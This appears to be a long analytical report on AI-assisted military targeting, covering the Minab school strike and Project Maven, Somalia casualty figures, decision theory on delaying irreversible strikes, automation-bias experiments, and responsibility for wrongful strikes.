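The death toll remains disputed. Iran's ambassador said the strike killed 150 students (Reuters, 2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, according to KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives a similar total of "about 180". Just Security gives at least 165 deaths, including teachers and parents. In September, a Bloomberg investigation drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry put the number of children killed at 123 or more. The Iranian and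 American figures differ most on the number of children, though the American figure is a minimum and doesn't rule out 168.

### The missed corrections

An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst recorded them in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

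The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some officials may have had a more direct warning. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform staff used to develop targets contained alerts about the old intelligence.

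*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site, and the staff had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours.

A military lawyer might not have caught the error either, because, as Just Security observes, a legal review based on the same old entry would have reached the same conclusion. When several people approve a target using the same information, their approvals can amount to only one check.

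### The unpublished inquiry

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. Lawmakers told reporters that a general from outside Central Command then reviewed the case and submitted a report in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then was because failures that went back years had to be examined.

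The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In early July, Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Later that month, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, when the report had been almost finished for months, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

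### What part AI played at Minab

The headline of Erfan's newsletter attributes the strike to AI, but the article describes a smaller role. The investigators reportedly found three failures that made one another worse: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, which had previously taken hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

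Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error.

The DIA's entry was wrong, and people had failed to correct it for years. It would have misled a staff that worked entirely on paper. It is not established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only displayed an entry that somebody had already chosen. A slower staff would have had a better chance of finding the mistake but might still have missed it.

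CNN's sources describe alerts that officers ignored, while Bloomberg's describe a program that failed to raise one. If both groups mean Maven, their accounts are hard to reconcile. If the alerts came from a different program, both accounts may be right. The difference matters because better software might fix a missing alert but would do little to stop officers from ignoring the alerts they already get.

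Just Security also suggests that AI "may have laundered" the old classification into the strike plan "with a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, since an entry from years ago can look current on a map full of live feeds, but no published evidence shows that it happened at Minab.

### Somalia before and after Maven

We can't tell from one school whether AI makes misidentification more common. In November 2026 the Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The main finding of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures needed to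 calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, an increase small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

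Looser rules for strikes are also a strong rival explanation. In early 2017 Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration loosened this requirement and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes.

The increase in strikes started before Maven arrived, as expected if the new rules caused it. Amnesty International dated the surge to April 2017, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of Trump's first year. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) includes cases of civilian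 casualties from October and November 2017, before Maven arrived.

But the new rules don't easily explain the whole increase, because about eight months of Airwars' "before" period came after the rules changed. Those months had already raised the earlier totals, and deaths still tripled afterwards. Commanders may have needed time to use their new freedom fully, or Maven may have found them more targets, which was one of its purposes. Splitting the earlier period at April 2017 would help separate these explanations, though eight months of strikes may be too few to show much.

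The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". Its modest conclusion holds up, since nothing in these figures suggests that Maven reduced harm. Still, strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more civilians without Maven.

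### The military's response

The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the figures.

US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, had answered earlier criticism in 2019 by saying that its 110 air strikes since June 2017 had killed more than 800 terrorists without killing or injuring any civilians. It added that the militant group al-Shabaab had an interest in inventing civilian casualties. Amnesty reported the same day that five strikes had killed 14 civilians and injured eight, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* recounts.

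Al-Shabaab does have that interest, and some allegations are stronger than others. By February 2020, Airwars had identified 61 events since 2007 in which American action allegedly harmed civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). In 31 of them, either Africa Command had confirmed the harm or Airwars had at least two credible sources. Airwars' totals could still be well off, but the claim that 110 strikes harmed nobody is hard to sustain on this evidence.

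### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria shows how an accurate detection can still lead to the wrong target. In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound near the village of Barisha to capture or kill the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

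If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, but the people who ordered the attack still had to establish who was inside. A test of how often a program recognises vehicles can't measure mistakes about their occupants, so better computer vision could give commanders more targets without making them any better at telling fighters from farm workers.

### Using AI to look for mistakes

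AI could also reduce misidentification if armed forces used it to check targets as well as find them. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want programs to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. At Minab, where the school had been online for years, such a check might well have caught the error.

The false alarms that make detectors dangerous do much less harm when a program is looking for targeting errors. Suppose 130 of 13,000 planned targets are wrong, and a program flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 117 wrong targets and about 644 correct ones. Only 15 per cent of its flags are right, but each false alarm takes someone just a few minutes to check against a recent photograph. Over a 38-day campaign, staff would review about 20 flagged targets a day. If they recognised every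 real mistake, 13 wrong targets would remain instead of 130.

The program would need information independent of the entry it was checking, and the reviewers would need the time and authority to remove a target. After the strike on Minab, according to Erfan, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that people had missed. This shows that such a check was possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was at fault.

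So far, armed forces have mostly used these systems to produce more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, as saying that their main purpose was to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If staff use the time AI saves to add more targets, they will have no more time to check each one than before.

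## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Checking a target takes time, and meanwhile the target may escape or attack. The check may still be worth the delay, because killing is irreversible. An army can rebuild a bridge that it bombed by mistake, but it cannot bring back the ten people who died in the Kabul courtyard. Holding fire is usually easier to reverse, since the commander may still be able to strike the next day.

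People usually compare options by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This works if they include every option, but they often compare only striking and not striking. When they leave out "wait, then decide", they treat a pause as a final refusal, which makes an immediate strike look better than it is.

### How sure a commander needs to be

Suppose first that waiting is impossible, so a commander must either strike now or let the target go for good. Let p be the probability that the target is correct. Striking carries a probability of 1 − p of incurring the cost of a wrong strike, W. Holding back carries a probability of p of incurring the cost of letting a real target go, H. Striking has the lower expected cost if (1 − p) × W is less than p × H, which rearranges to:

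Strike only if p > W ÷ (W + H)

| Cost of a wrong strike : cost of holding back | Probability required |
|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 4 : 1 | 80% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% |
| 99 : 1 | 99% |

If a correct strike would also kill two neighbours, the commander loses less by holding back, so H falls and the required probability rises.

Under this rule, a commander who strikes at 80 per cent confidence is treating a wrong strike as no more than four times as bad as a missed one, whether or not anyone has discussed the ratio. Overconfident advice lowers the ratio without anyone noticing. When the officials in Friedman's 2025 study said 90 per cent, they were right only 57 per cent of the time. A commander who struck on their advice might believe the ratio was nine to one, but would be acting as if it were about 1.3 to one.

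### What a delay is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying wilderness. A government that lets developers build on wild land can't get the wilderness back, but if it waits, it may learn how much the land is worth unspoiled. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this chance to learn gives preservation extra value, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

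This report calls the extra value "option value", though economists often say "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from a related idea based on dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Lethal strikes often meet all three conditions. Suppose a commander is 80 per cent sure of a target. A correct strike gains 10, a wrong one loses 40, and letting the target go counts as zero. The commander could also keep watching until certain, with a 30 per cent chance of losing the target in the meantime.

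| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 | 0 |
| Never strike | | 0 |
| Wait, then strike only if the target is correct | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 | 5.6 |

If the commander considers only the first two choices, they look equally good. Waiting is better than both because it gives up some of the possible gain but removes the risk of losing 40.

Bernanke (1980) applied the same reasoning to business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. He argued that a firm should commit itself only when waiting would cost more than the information it would gain is worth. In the example, waiting loses 2.4, which is 30 per cent of the expected gain of 8. The information is worth 8, because it prevents a 20 per cent chance of losing 40. Waiting is therefore better by 5.6, as shown in the table.

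The option of waiting also raises the probability needed to justify a strike. If the commander holds back now, the chance of missing a gain of 10 is only 30 per cent, so H falls from 10 to 3. The threshold rises from 40 ÷ 50, or 80 per cent, to 40 ÷ 43, or 93 per cent. At 95 per cent the commander should strike at once, since striking is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 6.65.

If the target is a building, the chance of losing it by waiting may be very small. If that chance is 1 per cent, the threshold in this example is 99.8 per cent. The school in Minab was not going to move, and staff could have looked at a recent photograph in minutes. Commanders have some reason to hurry at the start of a war, because people and equipment leave military sites once the bombing begins, but staff can check fixed sites beforehand.

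### When waiting teaches nothing

Watching a suspect for longer often fails to show whether he is a threat, though the example assumes it will. In Kabul, drone operators followed Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours and grew more confident in their mistaken belief that he was a threat. A delay like that doesn't protect an innocent person, and it gives a real target time to escape.

More information has option value only if it could change the decision. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's scenarios about bin Laden, analysts put the chance that he was in the compound at 70 per cent, which is below the example's 80 per cent threshold for a strike. If they have a 35 per cent chance of confirming his presence within a month, and the value of a strike if he is there is 10, waiting is worth 0.35 × 10, or 3.5, provided he stays there. If their estimate can only move to 60 or 80 per cent, waiting is worth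 nothing, because even at 80 per cent a strike has an expected value of zero.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption suits a drone watching a house, but not cases where people can learn only by acting. In those cases, a small first step may be better than either waiting or committing everything.

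### Kyushu first, Tokyo later

Truman did something like this in June 1945, when he approved the landing on Kyushu and deferred the decision on Tokyo. The Tokyo landing was not due until March 1946, so deferring the decision did not prolong the war. If Japan surrendered first, the United States would avoid the 87,500 casualties that the Joint War Plans Committee's table implied for that landing.

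Truman could get some of the information he needed without an invasion, such as decoded messages about Japanese reinforcements. But the Americans could find out how hard the Japanese would fight on their home islands only by landing there. By the committee's figures, invading Kyushu would have caused about 106,000 American casualties.

Even the approval of the Kyushu invasion left the choice open, since the landing was still 19 weeks away. Truman had to order preparations early to be able to invade in November. As Bernstein stresses, the approval supplemented the blockade and bombing, and the landing would go ahead only if they had not already brought a surrender.

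Keeping a choice open has little value if nobody is prepared to act on it. Bernstein notes that Truman and his advisers had made no significant preparations for a quick end to the war, and that Japan's conditional surrender offer of 10 August surprised them.

### People who die during the delay

Waiting can also kill people, and their deaths are just as final. Suppose that the target in the example, if real, will do harm worth 7 before the commander can confirm its identity. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (7 − 7), or zero, the same as striking at once. If the harm is any greater, the commander should not wait.

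Waiting in 1945 may have led to an enormous number of deaths. Bernstein criticises a recent argument against the bomb for ignoring people who would have died in occupied Asia if the war had continued. Using Newman's estimate of about 100,000 deaths a week, he calculates that a war lasting into early 1946 could have killed nearly two million more people. The lower estimate, for China alone, is between 23,000 and 46,000 deaths a week.

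At Newman's rate, one or two more weeks of war would have killed as many people as the two bombs did. At 23,000 a week, it would have taken five to nine weeks. Even the lower rate is far too high to treat waiting as the safe choice.

But these deaths count against a delay only if acting sooner would have prevented them. Deferring the decision on Tokyo did not prolong the occupation of China. Whether delaying the atomic bomb would have led to more of these deaths depends on when Japan would have surrendered without it, which historians still dispute.

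The bombing of Nagasaki is a harder case. It came three days after Hiroshima and on the same day as the Soviet attack, before the Americans could see how Japan's leaders would respond to both. Another week's pause would have spared Nagasaki without prolonging the war if those leaders were about to surrender anyway, but it could have led to tens of thousands more deaths in Asia if they surrendered only because of the second bomb. American leaders could not know which was true, but waiting was more attractive than it had been before Hiroshima, because they were about to learn much more.

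### How sure philosophers think a killer must be

The threshold rule treats deaths that a commander causes and deaths that a commander fails to prevent as the same kind of harm. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even if they bring about the best outcome, usually think killing is worse. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) criticises what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the certainty a soldier needs depends on the military and humanitarian stakes. The threshold rule is a simple version of this approach. If wrongly holding back is nine times as bad as wrongly striking, the rule lets a soldier deliberately kill someone who is 89 per cent likely to be a civilian.

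The rule is also easy to abuse by exaggerating the stakes. When Trump defended the boat strikes, he compared three deaths with 25,000 lives saved. With those numbers, the rule would permit an attack on a boat that had roughly one chance in 8,000 of carrying drugs.

Haque would forbid soldiers from intentionally killing anyone whom they don't reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, how certain they must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on the difference between killing and letting die. If the target poses no immediate threat, soldiers need "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant, except in rare cases. They must also take any risks needed to become sure enough, or hold their fire. Sending a patrol for a closer look, for example, puts soldiers at risk to protect a family that may be innocent.

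*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) responds that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the target is more likely than not a combatant. The article argues that giving extra weight to the wrongness of killing above this minimum counts the same consideration twice. It adds that this weight should be small anyway when soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

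*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) rejects a fixed standard such as the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and argues that deontologists should use decision theory instead. One problem with fixed standards arises in a series of strikes. If the standard is 95 per cent, a commander who is 95 per cent sure of each of 20 targets may approve each strike. But if the errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one strike will hit the wrong people. It is unclear whether the standard permits a single order for all 20.

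In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar describes a related problem with ignoring very small risks. A firefighter who may ignore any possibility below 1 per cent could divide a change in the weather into so many possible winds and temperatures that each falls below the limit. A planner could likewise split the chance that a building is civilian into separate chances that it is a home, a clinic, a school or a workshop.

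Lazar would still multiply values by probabilities, but would change the values. He argues that the higher the probability of innocence when the killer acted, the worse it is to kill an innocent person, because taking a bigger risk shows greater disrespect. If this raises the loss from a wrong strike in the earlier example from 40 to 50, striking now is worth −2 rather than zero. Lazar also notes that engineers already build artificial agents on decision theory. He warns that without a deontological version of the theory, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", judging acts only by their outcomes.

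If a man is 30 per cent likely to be carrying a bomb that would kill thousands, Haque's minimum forbids killing him intentionally, while Lazar's approach might permit it. An absolute ban is hard to accept in that case, but an exception for enormous stakes would give officials a reason to exaggerate them. A government that allows such an exception should have someone other than those officials check the forecast.

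### Permissible or only excusable

A soldier can be as sure as any of these theories requires and still kill an innocent person. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses a man who shoots an actor holding an unloaded gun because he reasonably believes she is about to murder him. In McMahan's view the killing is unjustified but fully excused, meaning that the man acted wrongly but isn't to blame. Shooting her would plainly have been wrong if he had known the truth, and McMahan doesn't see how ignorance could make it right.

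McMahan accepts an awkward result of this view. People facing uncertainty may be able to judge only what is morally reasonable to do, and may not learn until later whether it was permissible. The tribunal that tried Rendulic was more forgiving, at least in law, because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan proposes a compromise. The person the defender harms must actually be culpable, but if so, the defender's mistakes about how much force was necessary don't make the force unjustified. Applied to air strikes, this would make bombing an innocent family unjustified, however reasonable the mistake, but might still justify bombing a real attacker whom police could have arrested. McMahan replies that the compromise would justify too much, including killing someone who was only about to give the defender a spiteful pinch, as long as the defender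 believed, even unreasonably, that the attack was deadly.

Whether an attacker is justified or only excused affects what the victims may do. In McMahan (2005), *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, a stranded driver knocks on a door, and the resident mistakes the driver for his twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the driver may kill the resident if he has no other way to survive, even though the resident's mistake was reasonable. McMahan argues more generally that blameless people can be liable to defensive force if they are responsible for an unjustified threat. By that reasoning, someone might be allowed to protect an innocent family by attacking a drone crew that is about to fire on the family in good faith.

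An excuse doesn't cancel what the attacker owes the survivors. Lazar thinks that even a permissible act can wrong someone and call for an apology or reparation, so a finding that a strike was lawful doesn't settle whether the attacker owes the survivors anything.

### What a calibrated forecast can settle

If a forecast is well calibrated, the commander can trust the probability p it gives. Armed forces could also record how often targets escape when commanders wait, and how often a longer look changes an identification. The claim that there is no time to wait is itself a forecast, and these records would help test it.

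Calibration doesn't measure how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed one. Suppose two officers trust the same estimate of a 90 per cent chance that a target is the right one, and neither can wait. The first thinks a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed one, and so requires a probability of at least 80 per cent. The second thinks it is 19 times as bad and requires at least 95 per cent. Only the first would strike, though they agree on the facts. If the first officer approves 100 such strikes, about ten will hit the wrong target even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

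## How people respond to machine advice about killing

An officer who will strike only at 90 per cent certainty must still decide whether to believe an adviser who reports that figure. If the adviser is a program, the officer may trust it too much, which is called automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

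People have died both because operators relied too much on a machine and because they wrongly rejected its output. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence missiles hit two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three British and American airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to the system's automated identification and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

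Automation bias can make people act on a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also make them miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab. If they skipped their own check for that reason, they made an error of omission.

### Experiments with strikes and aircraft

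In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked participants in a simulated strike to identify targets as enemies or civilians, partly from memory, and decide whether to kill them. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Some deference was reasonable, since participants were unsure of their own answers and did not know the advice was random.

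Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI switched answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25 per cent among those with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures measure reliance on AI rather than bias. The figure for the most knowledgeable group also comes from few people, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI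 correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
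| Estimated rate in rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right at first, and the cadets probably had more right answers to abandon. If both groups' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon a right answer about a third of the time, and the cadets about a tenth of the time.

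The reason for the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, though they say they can't prove it. In their analysis, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

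The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because the paper seems to count some agreement with the AI as rejection. It counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would seem to have rejected the advice. The 516 rounds are about as many as the cadets would have had if the paper counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with them. At the cadets' practice accuracy, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 12 per cent of rounds, so they can hardly have rejected it in 44 per cent.

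### What participants heard about the adviser

The researchers told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated.

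Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was uninformative because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. The cadets' habit of relying more on systems described as tested would therefore protect them only if the description was true. An officer who pays attention to claims about testing is more likely to be misled by a false one than an officer who ignores them.

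Neither aircraft experiment gave participants a casualty estimate or a numerical probability. The earlier experiments on percentages used numbers, but they came from human analysts. A useful experiment would show officers the same strike with a machine's forecast of either three or 30 civilian deaths, and vary the stated confidence, to see whether the forecast or the confidence changes their decision.

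### Civilians, cadets and experienced officers

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their later study with Samotin weakens that defence because the cadets did the task differently from civilians.

Experiments with civilians may exaggerate automation bias in general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also tested experts this way, and found much weaker evidence than the other six. Many of those six recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer.

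But experiments can also understate the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, and in the easier rounds participants could check it against a guide. An officer whose program has been right 200 times in a row may stop checking. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, which may have mattered more at Minab.

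Surveys of American military personnel by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, are partly reassuring. Kahn and colleagues report that respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". An officer might sincerely express that caution in a questionnaire and still approve a target list without reading it at the end of a long shift. Surveys of cadets, who have yet to command anyone, can't show how often that happens.

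### The promise that a human decides

Governments often answer worries about AI targeting by promising that a person will make the final decision. In April 2026, Trump told Time magazine that he would not let AI make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026). *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, also says that commanders remain "the final arbiters of lethal force".

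On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses testified that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses. Two came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which have long criticised military uses of AI, and none represented the Pentagon or a software company.

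The witnesses' concern is still sound. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists reasons why a person "in the loop" may be unable to intervene: they may not understand the system, may not see every step, may be too slow or may have automation bias. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also doubts that people who double-check a language model will catch every mistake. In the institute's *Generative AI Is Learning to Spy for the US Military*, she says that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation".

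A person who reviews a program's advice can still prevent a killing. Wood and Rebera imagine a program that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees that the man has no weapon and does not attack. Wood and Rebera also argue that a trained soldier may notice moral reasons to spare someone whom a program has correctly identified as a lawful target.

The officer in the example has enough time to watch a video that shows the truth. In Kabul, people watched Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours and misread what they saw. Whether having a person decide makes a strike more acceptable depends on how likely that person is to notice a mistake and stop the strike.

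Human Rights Watch, whose deputy director for technology and human rights testified at the hearing, also warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that states may "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Even if a program accurately estimates a 90 per cent probability that a man is a militant, somebody still has to judge whether killing him would justify the expected harm to his neighbours.

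### What a meaningful approval requires

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence. An Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect. In the Iran war, American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have had 84 seconds for each target. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 57 hours of work a day, enough to require eight reviewers.

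Eight reviewers is a small number for a force that can strike 342 targets a day. A shortage of time for review can therefore result from a staffing decision, such as the reported cut to Central Command's civilian-harm team, even when officials present the shortage as a fact of modern war. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

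Time to review a recommendation helps little if the reviewer sees only the evidence that the program used, such as the outdated entry for the school in Minab. A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation first may never form an independent opinion, so it may also help if reviewers write down their own judgement before they see it, as participants did in the aircraft experiments.

The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the strike, and must be able to use it without being punished. Suppose an officer's career would suffer nine times as much from letting a real militant escape as from approving a wrong strike that the software had recommended. Under the threshold rule for strikes, an officer who cared only about their career would approve any target with more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. Wood and colleagues list action bias, a preference for doing something over doing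 nothing, among the concerns about these systems, and it would also make officers more likely to approve strikes.

Commanders may reasonably worry that officers who face no penalty for refusing will refuse too often. They could let a second officer reconsider a refusal, provided that officer has to answer the reasons for it and can't overturn it by rank alone. They could also correct officers who refuse carelessly, as long as an honest but mistaken refusal does no more damage to a career than an honest but mistaken approval.

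Reviewers can refuse many recommended targets and still miss most of the wrong ones. If 10 of 100 recommended targets are wrong, a reviewer who refuses 10 at random will stop one wrong strike on average and let nine through. A better test than the refusal rate is to slip false targets into the list during exercises and count how many the reviewers find.

A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would define "ultimate human responsibility" as requiring that a commander or operator be able to exercise "informed human agency". The word "informed" is a good start, because a signature alone would not meet that standard. But the definition applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

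### Who answers for a mistake

After a wrong strike, everyone involved may have a plausible reason to blame someone else. The analyst can say that the commander made the decision. The commander can say that the staff and the software had found no problem. The software maker can say that the customer supplied the data, much as Palantir did after Minab. All three may be telling the truth, and the victims' families may still find nobody who accepts responsibility. Philosophers call the most serious version of this problem a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a harm and no person seems fully to blame.

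Defenders of current practice reply that command responsibility already covers this. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* notes that US Army doctrine gives commanders final authority to approve targets and acceptable levels of risk. It argues that machines may help find targets, but "they do not inherit command responsibility".

Software does not remove the commander's duty, but "command responsibility" has two meanings. In military practice, commanders answer for what their units do. In international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a target is often not a crime, so the criminal doctrine may not apply. After a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law.

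Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating officers who use opaque systems like the handlers of military dogs. Handlers can't know exactly what a dog will do, but they are responsible for learning its strengths and limits and for deciding when to use it. By this reasoning, an officer can't escape blame by saying the system was opaque. Wood also warns that a system could find enemy vehicles reliably without accounting for nearby civilians, so an officer who trusts it to find vehicles should not assume it has also accounted for civilians.

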